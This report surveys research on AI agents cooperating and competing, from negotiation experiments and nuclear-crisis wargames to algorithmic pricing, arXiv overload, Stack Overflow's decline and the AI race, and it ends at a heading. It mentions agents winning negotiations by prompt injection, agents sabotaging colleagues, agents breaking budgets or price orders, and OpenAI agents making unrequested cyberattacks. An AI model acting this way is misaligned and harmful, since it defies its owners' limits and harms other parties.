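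Other results are more encouraging. In one test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't. This resembles the hiring task that Córdova and colleagues gave to people. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the weaker groups failed either to share what they knew or to use what the others told them.

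Newer models were also better at noticing when one of four sources was lying. Trivedi and colleagues would expect a trend like this if scale alone produced cooperation, but a company that finds a problem in one model can also train the next one to avoid it. The experiments can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of greater ability.

### Thousands of negotiations

*PieArena* (2026), a negotiation test that includes 167 sessions between people at an elite business school, found that the best AI agents negotiate at the level of MBA students. But a competent negotiator may use its skill to win a larger share of a deal that would have happened anyway.

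Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, studied this with 15,000 negotiations. Five models bought from and sold to each other and themselves. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum, and they had ten rounds to agree. In two-thirds of the cases, a deal could benefit both. The table shows how much of the available gain each model captured on average when it made such a deal:

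| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% |

Suppose a seller will accept 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100, so a deal creates a gain of 40 for them to split. When o3 sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer kept only 11.6% of the gain on average, equivalent to paying about 95 in this example. When o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, it kept 61.8%, equivalent to paying about 75. The choice of model could therefore change the price by about half of the gain.

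Tough bargaining didn't prevent deals. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. But o3 lowered its price quickly, and it closed more than 95% of the worthwhile deals, whether buying or selling. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but closed only 86%.

These rates are much higher than in Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, where even the best procedure misses almost half of the worthwhile trades. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the gap between the two secret prices was often wide here, and the models may not have bargained as selfishly as perfect reasoners would.

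A strong model could also push a weaker one into a bad deal. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its minimum price 11.5% of the time, despite explicit orders not to. Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* describes a similar failure, in which a buyer's agent with a $500 budget for a phone agreed to pay $900.

A gentler style seems to have worked better in a much larger competition. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warm agents tended to do better, while aggressive ones sometimes got good terms but more often ended in deadlock. The results may differ partly because of what counts as aggressive, since o3 opened with a high price but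 then conceded quickly, so it wasn't aggressive throughout. The competition also compared instructions, while Bergemann and colleagues compared models that all had the same instructions.

Some successful tactics in the competition had no human equivalent, such as prompt injection, where an agent hides a command in a message to make the other side's model follow it. An agent that wins this way creates no value for anyone else. If such attacks became common, owners would have good reason to stop their agents from exchanging messages with unfamiliar parties.

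A delegate also needs to know its owner's preferences, as well as how to bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat about their tastes. Agents agreed with their owners about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners. The researchers also reran the trading many times without the people and found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal.

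### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models handle a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident made an action more extreme than the player had chosen.

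The models used nuclear weapons often, though rarely on the largest scale:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents that made an already extreme choice worse, while Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

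GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. A known last turn removes the threat of later retaliation, as in a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

Payne also argues that credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. Two copies of Claude that found each other believable reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. The evidence for this is thin, because two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's word and their game lasted 40 turns, while two copies of Gemini that didn't trust each other's word reached nuclear use in the first turn. Each pair played only one game, so chance could explain the differences.

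The set-up probably encouraged escalation too. Each game ended with a winner, either by knockout or on the final balance, so there were hardly any settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting (Fearon's bargaining range).

Models chose nuclear use less often when asked for a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend what a country should do in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises that could escalate. In those crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8–23% of their answers, but no model chose actual use in more than 1.9%. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a 1.9% chance of nuclear use in each turn would lead to it in about a quarter of games, far fewer than Payne observed. Much of the difference must come from facing an opponent who also escalates and from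 playing to win.

### Small changes in wording

The answers in these crisis studies are also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model each question five times, with the options in a different order, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models were most likely to choose a nuclear option when advising North Korea, though the scenario was otherwise the same.

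*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of the question can matter as much as the strategy. In the scenario tested, a country with nuclear weapons faces one without them in the last round. When the armed country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the question was in English, telling the model to write out its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Five of the nine models tested launched in most runs regardless of the language.

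A percentage from such a study therefore applies only to one model and one wording of the prompt. This makes the simulations a poor guide to what a government's AI adviser would recommend in a real crisis. Sensitivity to wording is also a risk in itself, because two officials who asked the same system the same question in different words could get opposite advice. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so bad advice is a more immediate danger than a machine that launches them by itself.

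### Missing institutions and changing models

Anthropic points out that its agents have "no reputation to lose" and no court to appeal to. A builder who sabotaged two colleagues would lose future work and might face a judge. The lack of such consequences in the experiment may explain some of the agents' bad behaviour in the conflict over the program.

People also do badly in bare conditions, as Koster and colleagues' players did when they received equal shares of a common pool. Most of the simulations have no human group playing by exactly the same rules, so they can't show whether AI agents cooperate worse than people would. They are more useful for testing rules. Prices improved outcomes in Krishnan's crowded market. Researchers could also add fines to GovSim, or a public record of past behaviour to the pricing game, and see what changes.

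However, it may be harder for agents than for people to build a reputation, because an owner can replace the model an agent runs on. One model's record of honest dealing is weak evidence of how the next will behave, since Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 behaved so differently when their orders conflicted.

The same turnover makes the research go out of date quickly. The best models in the original GovSim study are from 2024, and most of the models in the Yale negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran are from 2025. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) still ran GovSim on older models such as GPT-4.1, with every team consisting of copies of one model. Results that depend on a model's skill, such as the failure to work out a safe catch, may already be obsolete. The warning from the flooded queue will probably stay relevant for longer, because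 each agent, however capable, gains by sending more requests until somebody limits or charges for them.

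## Field evidence from markets, shared services and public debate

Researchers can rerun a simulation without the AI, but they can't do this with a real market, where many other things change at the same time. To tell what the AI caused, they need a comparison, such as similar businesses that didn't adopt it or the trend before it was introduced. Good comparisons are available for some uses of AI but scarce for others.

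### Petrol stations that match each other's prices

Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high in a simulation, but real markets are less stable. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers could follow each one from 2016 to 2018.

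The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three aspects of its pricing changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-run station might be both more profitable and quicker to buy software. The researchers therefore used differences between brands, since stations are more likely to adopt the software if their chain's head office promotes it, whatever their managers are like. This method works as long as head offices didn't choose when to promote it for reasons that also affected local profits.

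A 2021 version by Assad and colleagues reports what happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices:

| Stations in the local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues put the last figure at 28%, so its exact size is uncertain, but the pattern is more certain. The published version also covers places with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted algorithmic pricing.

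This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, stations without local rivals should have gained too, but their highest prices fell. Where two rivals both adopted the software, the average price rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre fill-up.

The speed at which sellers can respond to a price cut probably explains much of this. Suppose two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning €500 a day each. One cuts its price by 2 cents and sells at a rate of 8,000 litres a day until the other matches the cut. If the rival takes a day to do so, the first station earns €640 that day. If the rival's software matches the cut within half an hour, the first station earns only about €405, less than if it had left its price alone. When only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting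 its slower rival, so high prices don't last.

The stations behaved much as this example predicts. Where both had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to respond immediately to the other's price cuts, but not to its price rises, and the more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the programs, which would be consistent with the programs needing time to learn that price cuts are unprofitable.

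But price records can't show what the programs learned, and Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved. Other theoretical work suggests that fast pricing software can raise prices without collusion. Motorists pay more either way, but the difference matters in court because competition law mostly punishes agreements between sellers rather than high prices themselves.

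### Rent-setting software and the law

The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, a Texas company that sells landlords software that recommends rents. The US Department of Justice alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, not just public prices, and so helped them align their rents. Advertised rents can leave out discounts such as a free month. A landlord whose software uses data from rivals' signed leases has less need to guess what they charge, and less reason to fear being undercut.

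RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025. The company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. It agreed to several changes:

- **Live data:** RealPage will stop using competitors' confidential information when its software calculates a rent.
- **Training data:** It will not train its models on active leases. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that some training data must be at least a year old.
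- **Surveys:** It will stop running market surveys to collect such information, according to ProPublica.
- **Automatic acceptance:** The software will not accept its own recommendations unless the landlord turns this feature on.
- **Supervision:** A court-approved monitor will check compliance, and RealPage will help the government in its case against property managers, as the law firm Reed Smith explains.

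The court gave final approval to a separate settlement with the landlord Greystar in March 2026, according to Fowler (2026) in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*. RealPage's own settlement won approval in May, but MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes that approval as final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. By the start of July, the court had also entered a final judgment covering another landlord, LivCor, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

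These terms restrict the use of confidential data but don't ban pricing software altogether. The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could carry on mostly as before. The German petrol stations could watch each other's public prices, and two landlords whose programs tracked advertised rents and quickly matched every cut might reach the same result without breaking these rules. New York went further in 2025 with a law against software that combines several landlords' data to recommend rents, and RealPage has challenged it in court.

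RealPage settled with the department instead of going to trial, so no court decided whether its software had raised rents, or by how much.

### More papers than volunteers can check

Pricing software can harm customers by helping sellers cooperate. A more common problem is that AI lets people send far more to services that others have to run. arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers before journals review them, depends on volunteers to keep out unsuitable work. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers and almost 9,000 support requests in September 2026.

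The earlier trend gives a rough idea of how much AI contributed to this. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then doubled again in two years. At the earlier growth rate, they would have reached about 25,000 in 2026.

The extra 15,000 papers include some sound work, and AI tools didn't necessarily write them. Many more people now research AI, and AI also speeds up good research. But arXiv has also received more thin papers and more studies split into several papers. The chair of its editorial advisory council, quoted in Gault (2026), says a small share of authors send many poor papers and take up much of the volunteers' time. Other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

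If checking a paper takes ten minutes, September's papers alone required about 6,700 hours of unpaid work. An author who uses AI to write five extra papers may save days of effort and hope that one of them succeeds. At that rate, volunteers spend 50 minutes checking those five papers, and authors further down the queue wait longer.

arXiv had tried several other remedies. It stopped taking most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to find an established one to endorse them, and threatened a one-year ban for submitting careless AI-written work. On 1 October 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. October still set a record of 42,152 papers, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported.

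A record number of papers doesn't prove that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many would have arrived without it. The cap affects only people who would have sent more than two. Suppose 990 authors send one paper each and ten authors send 20 each, for a total of 1,190. The cap cuts this to 1,010, but if 200 more people then send one paper each, the total rises to 1,210. The volunteers have more papers to handle than before, though only 20 come from the ten heaviest users, down from 200.

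Teams can also get around the limit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a team of ten could take turns and send 20 a month, which a scientist working alone can't do. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is fitting the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare, when AI may let one person produce several good results in a month. Rejected papers also count towards the limit.

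A fee would let that scientist submit a third paper and could fund more checking, but arXiv is meant to be open to everyone, including authors who can't pay. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what rate of publication is now reasonable.

### Cover letters that stopped meaning anything

Cheap writing can damage a market even if the number of messages stays the same, because a letter that takes no effort no longer shows who is keen or able. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short coding jobs. Employers there may receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

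Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job. Before applicants had such models, an application that scored one standard deviation higher improved the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. This was a large advantage, since most bids were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to favor tailored applications, because the people who wrote them had usually spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job.

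After language models became common, employers' preference for tailored applications fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted which applicants would finish the job. Click records show that, among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from people who had spent less time on them, which helps explain the change.

This before-and-after comparison can't separate AI's effect on letters from its effects on the jobs. Galdin and Silbert therefore used the earlier data to build a model of the market, then removed the information that letters gave employers. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. The simulation changed nothing else, so these figures don't measure what happened on the site.

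*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer.com, also found that letters became less informative, but found no change in wages or in how often employers and workers matched. The two studies partly agree, because a website can fill the same 100 jobs with less suitable people, and a count of jobs filled won't show the difference. However, the second study covered only six months, and employers on this site can also look at past reviews. Galdin and Silbert estimate that such visible information reveals little about ability, so the two studies differ on how well employers can do without the letters.

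Field experiments offer a cleaner test because researchers can choose which applicants get AI help. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters pay little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued a good letter written by a person more highly. That gives applicants a reason to hide their use of AI, which recruiters will often struggle to detect.

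### Questions that no longer become public

Shared knowledge can also suffer when people stop contributing. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask questions and anyone can read the answers. It received 109,120 new questions in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*).

The decline had started long before. Monthly questions peaked at 207,169 in March 2014, and many users blame the decline on the site's unfriendly treatment of beginners. But if questions had kept falling at their average rate from 2014 to 2022, the site would still have received about 82,000 in September 2026.

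del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with similar websites that had less to fear from ChatGPT. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which it was then bad at. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites. Experts and beginners both posted less, and the fall was greater for the most widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had the most training data.

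Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, question such estimates. They compared 26 advice forums on Reddit, a discussion website, with 90 hobby forums over the same months. Posts in the advice forums didn't fall, and the results rule out a drop of more than 3.4%. They then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as those in earlier studies, because different kinds of forum had already been growing at different rates. For example, posts in forums for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT appeared, but they had been falling at about that rate for years.

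This is a good reason to distrust a small fall measured over six months, and it shows that people haven't stopped asking each other for help in general. It doesn't explain a 99% fall on Stack Overflow, where people ask the kind of factual question that language models handle best.

The kinds of questions that declined also suggest that AI was a cause. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions had fallen from about 33% to 7% of the total, while advanced ones had risen from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mostly on topics the site already covered well. The researchers found no similar shift in topics between 2019 and 2022.

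Stack Overflow sees this trend as encouraging. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says developers now bring it harder questions and use it to check AI answers. But if the Python figures held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200, even as their share grew, because the total shrank so much. Experts may also be leaving. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study of 24,304 contributors in which those with the best reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate.

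The same change may be happening where programmers share their work. *Coding Alone?* examined GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code, and found that the link between how much developers produced and how much they took part in public had weakened. Developers may now be getting from AI the help they once got from colleagues' comments and reviews.

### Who pays for the saved effort

A scientist, a job applicant and a programmer can each save time with AI, but each leaves other people worse off. Suppose a programmer needs 20 minutes to write a public question, and the answer later saves 50 readers ten minutes each. If the programmer asks an AI privately instead, the programmer saves 20 minutes and the readers together lose more than eight hours. Individual programmers have no reason to take that loss into account.

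The loss is smaller if the 50 readers can ask the AI too. For an old and well-documented problem, they may get their answer faster. The danger is greatest with new software, which appears little in models' training data. Models learned much of their programming from public questions, but the record of a private chat belongs to the company that runs the AI, and only that company can learn from it.

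Overuse and lack of contributions call for different remedies. Employers and arXiv's volunteers have too much to read, so limiting or charging for what people send them could help. A limit wouldn't help Stack Overflow, which needs people to contribute. The site could reward contributors, or make it easy for programmers to publish a useful answer from a private chat. The company has also started a service where AI agents share and check solutions, which might make up for the missing contributions if the answers are reliable. If they aren't, somebody will have to check them, and the site could also end up with more than people can review, as arXiv has.

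### Notes that need support from both sides

AI and related statistical methods can also help a crowd use its attention better. The social network X lets volunteers write short notes that correct or explain misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system, now called Community Notes, began in 2021.

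A simple majority vote would favour whichever side had more volunteers. X's published method instead tries to explain each rating as a sum:

*predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)*

The software estimates all these numbers from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. It then relies mainly on the note's general helpfulness, the part of its support that doesn't depend on viewpoint.

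Suppose 80 raters lean left and 20 lean right. Note A pleases 90% of the left and 10% of the right, while note B pleases 60% of each. Note A gets more approvals, 74 to 60. But if the two viewpoints count equally, note A's support is 50% and note B's is still 60%. The method attributes the rest of note A's support to its slant and ranks note B higher.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of attaching a note to a post on X. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that had no visible note. A note cut later reposts by almost half, but it cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

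The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that X had published fewer than 10% of about 1.7 million Community Notes. Some of the rest didn't merit publication, but accurate notes on bitterly divisive subjects also struggle to win support from both sides. The method selects notes that opponents accept, which aren't always the ones most needed. If both sides share a mistake, a note that repeats it could win their support.

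In July 2025, X began to let AI systems write notes, while people continued to decide which ones to show. AI can write notes faster than people can, and it can also combine several rival notes into one that more people accept. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) found in an experiment that participants preferred such combined notes to the best existing note about 75% of the time. But participants were judging helpfulness, and a system that learns to please raters may come to sound balanced without being right.

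AI writers could also recreate arXiv's problem, since they can write thousands of notes while the number of volunteer raters stays the same. If each note needs 20 ratings and volunteers supply 20,000 a day, they can fully rate 1,000 notes a day. If 10,000 notes arrived each day, most wouldn't get enough ratings, including good ones written by people. X therefore has to ration its raters' attention, for example by letting an AI system submit more notes only when its earlier ones have done well.

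Community Notes still requires approval from people with opposing views, a protection that many AI features lack. For example, X's AI feature wrote explanations with an anti-abortion slant, and no such group had to approve them.

### AI in public consultations

Governments have used similar methods to find agreement on policy. In 2015, Taiwan invited drivers, passengers and officials to discuss how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. They used Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people by how they vote and highlights statements that all the groups support. People can't reply directly to each other, which makes quarrels harder to start. Taiwan's later rules included several of the widely supported points, including insurance for passengers.

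The Taiwan case shows that a government can use such a system for a real decision, but not that the software changed the decision. Officials might have reached the same rules after an ordinary consultation, and there was no comparable case without the software to check this against.

Language models now make larger exercises possible. In 2025, almost 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the city's future and cast more than a million votes on them. AI from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarise the results. More than half of the ideas won at least 80% approval. But residents chose whether to take part, and they could approve one idea without giving up another. If ten popular projects cost $10 million each and the city has $30 million, it still has to decide which three to fund.

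The British government ran a better test of a narrower task when it used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials sorted the same responses, and the government reported that they and the tool found nearly the same themes. This supports using AI to save officials' time, but it is weaker evidence that the tool catches rare comments. The tool could miss a danger that only one nurse described and still match the officials' results almost entirely.

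Public consultations are also easy to fill with fake comments. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had produced more than 7 million of them with simple software. Investigators could spot many of the fakes by their repeated wording, but a language model can write each comment differently. A government that counts comments now needs to check who sent them, or to invite a random sample of citizens, as some assemblies do.

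These exercises involve real policies and much larger groups than Tessler and colleagues' study of the Habermas Machine. But none has that study's controlled comparison, so it is unclear whether AI helped people agree or only made existing agreement easier to see.

### Deals that leave no record

Most of the harms in these cases were easy to count because they showed up in somebody's records. arXiv knows how many papers it received, and anyone can look up how far the number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen. Benefits can go uncounted. If a tenant and a landlord use a chatbot to settle a dispute in an evening, nobody counts the court case they avoided. Nor does anyone count the contract that two small firms sign because AI translated it for them.

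Some platforms do keep the right records. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) studied a new translation system on the shopping website eBay. They compared trade affected by the system with trade that wasn't, and estimated that the system raised exports by about 11%. These deals were between people who might otherwise not have understood each other. Current AI translates much better than that system did, so it may increase trade more, although better translation helps less once buyers can understand the listings.

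Missing records can also hide harm. Motorists can't see the lower price they would have paid if two stations had competed, and a good programmer who loses a job to a worse programmer rarely learns why. People who run a successful consultation are also more likely to publicise it than people whose consultation changed nothing. A count of visible successes and failures could therefore be wrong in either direction.

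Companies and governments could reduce this uncertainty by introducing AI tools in stages, in randomly chosen places. A small claims court, for instance, could offer an AI mediator in half of its districts, then compare them with the rest on how many disputes people settled, how long the disputes took and whether both sides kept to the terms. It would also need to count new claims, because people may file more of them if disputes become cheaper to settle.

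## The race to build AI as a case study

The race to build advanced AI is a cooperation problem that AI itself creates. Companies and governments would all be safer if everyone took more care, but each fears that a rival will overtake it if it slows down alone. Researchers cannot study the race by randomly assigning half the world's AI companies to slow down, because there is only one race and it is still going on.

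### Two labs and a choice

Suppose two labs are each building a powerful AI system. If both take care, they share the market and get 50 each. A lab that hurries while the other takes care wins the whole market, worth 100, but with probability *s* its system causes a disaster and it gets nothing. The careful lab gets nothing in either case. If both hurry, each is equally likely to win, so each gets 50 times the chance of avoiding disaster. One lab's payoffs are then:

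| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 50 | 0 |
| Hurry, if *s* is 20% | 80 | 40 |
| Hurry, if *s* is 60% | 40 | 20 |

At a 20% risk, a lab does better by hurrying whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore hurry and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by taking care, so this is a social dilemma. At a 60% risk, a lab facing a careful rival does better by taking care too. It is now an equilibrium for both labs to take care, but also for both to hurry, as in the stag hunt. The problem is now one of trust, because a lab does better by taking care only if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

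The dilemma turns into a trust problem once the risk passes 50%. Above that level, higher risk makes cooperation easier. At a 90% risk, being careful is the better choice even if the rival has only a 12% chance of doing the same.

The labs may disagree about the risk, though, and one optimistic lab is enough to start the race. A lab that believes the risk is 20% will hurry whatever its rival does. A rival that believes the risk is 60% would have taken care alongside a like-minded lab, but now it hurries too, because hurrying gives it a payoff of 20 and taking care gives it nothing.

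These payoffs also leave out the harm to people outside the labs. At a 1% risk, a lab that hurries alone has an expected payoff of 99. If a disaster would cost the rest of the world 100,000, the expected harm is 1,000, ten times the value of the whole market. Making labs bear some of that loss can remove the incentive to hurry alone. If each lab counted any disaster as costing it 200, hurrying alone at a 20% risk would yield 80 − 40 = 40, less than the 50 from mutual care. Legal liability could have this effect, but only up to the amount that would bankrupt the lab.

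### When knowing more makes the race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which teams choose how much care to take, rather than choosing between only two options. A team is faster the more able it is and the less care it takes. The fastest team wins, and its system is more likely to be safe the more care it took.

Suppose two teams each have an ability between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and choose a level of care between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its ability minus its care. The winner's care is also the probability that its system is safe, and a team gets nothing if its rival wins. The chance of disaster in equilibrium depends on what the teams know:

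| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% |
| Both teams' ability | about 42% |

Teams that know nothing about their relative abilities take full care, because a gap in ability will probably decide the race anyway. But a leader who knows that it is ahead by only 0.3 can take only 0.3 of care, on a scale where 1 is full care. If it took more, its rival could overtake it while still taking a little care. The chance of disaster in that race is 70%. A leader that knows it is ahead by more than 1 can take full care and still win.

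Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow with the number of teams and with how much they dislike a rival winning. If the losing team got half the value of its rival's success, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 could set its level of care at 0.6. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make the race safer even if it didn't limit anyone's speed.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, suggest that one way to make companies more willing to cooperate is to reduce what a company loses by being careful when others aren't. In the two-lab game with a 60% risk, suppose a careful lab that loses the race still gets 15, perhaps from government contracts that only careful labs can win. A lab then needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will be careful, instead of two-thirds sure, for being careful to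 be the better choice.

They also favour opening AI development to more oversight, which could build trust by showing rivals that a lab is careful. The finding that knowledge can be dangerous concerns a different kind of knowledge, since the pressure comes from learning that a rival is close behind. An inspector could in principle report on a lab's safety tests without revealing its progress. In practice this would be difficult, because rivals who learn that a new model needs stronger protection against misuse in biology also learn what the model can do.

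*The Tragedy of Productivity* is more pessimistic about the race. It scores several cooperation problems by how hard they are to solve, and rates the governance of transformative AI as the hardest, above climate change and nuclear weapons. AI also compares badly with successful arms-control cases on most of eight dimensions. The scores are the author's own judgements. The underlying theorem has a computer-checked proof, but it applies to AI only if those in the race really do gain more by hurrying, whatever others do.

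### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories feared that AI could soon take over AI research and speed up progress beyond people's ability to control it. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field.

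Many of the signatories help lead the companies in the race. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. That common knowledge could matter a great deal in a trust problem, where a lab wants to take care if it expects the others to. In a social dilemma, though, a lab's leaders could sign sincerely and still hurry.

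Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
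2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the plan, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

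In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he revealed a training delay at the same time.

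The November plan was received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means companies bending regulation to serve themselves.

### What governments did

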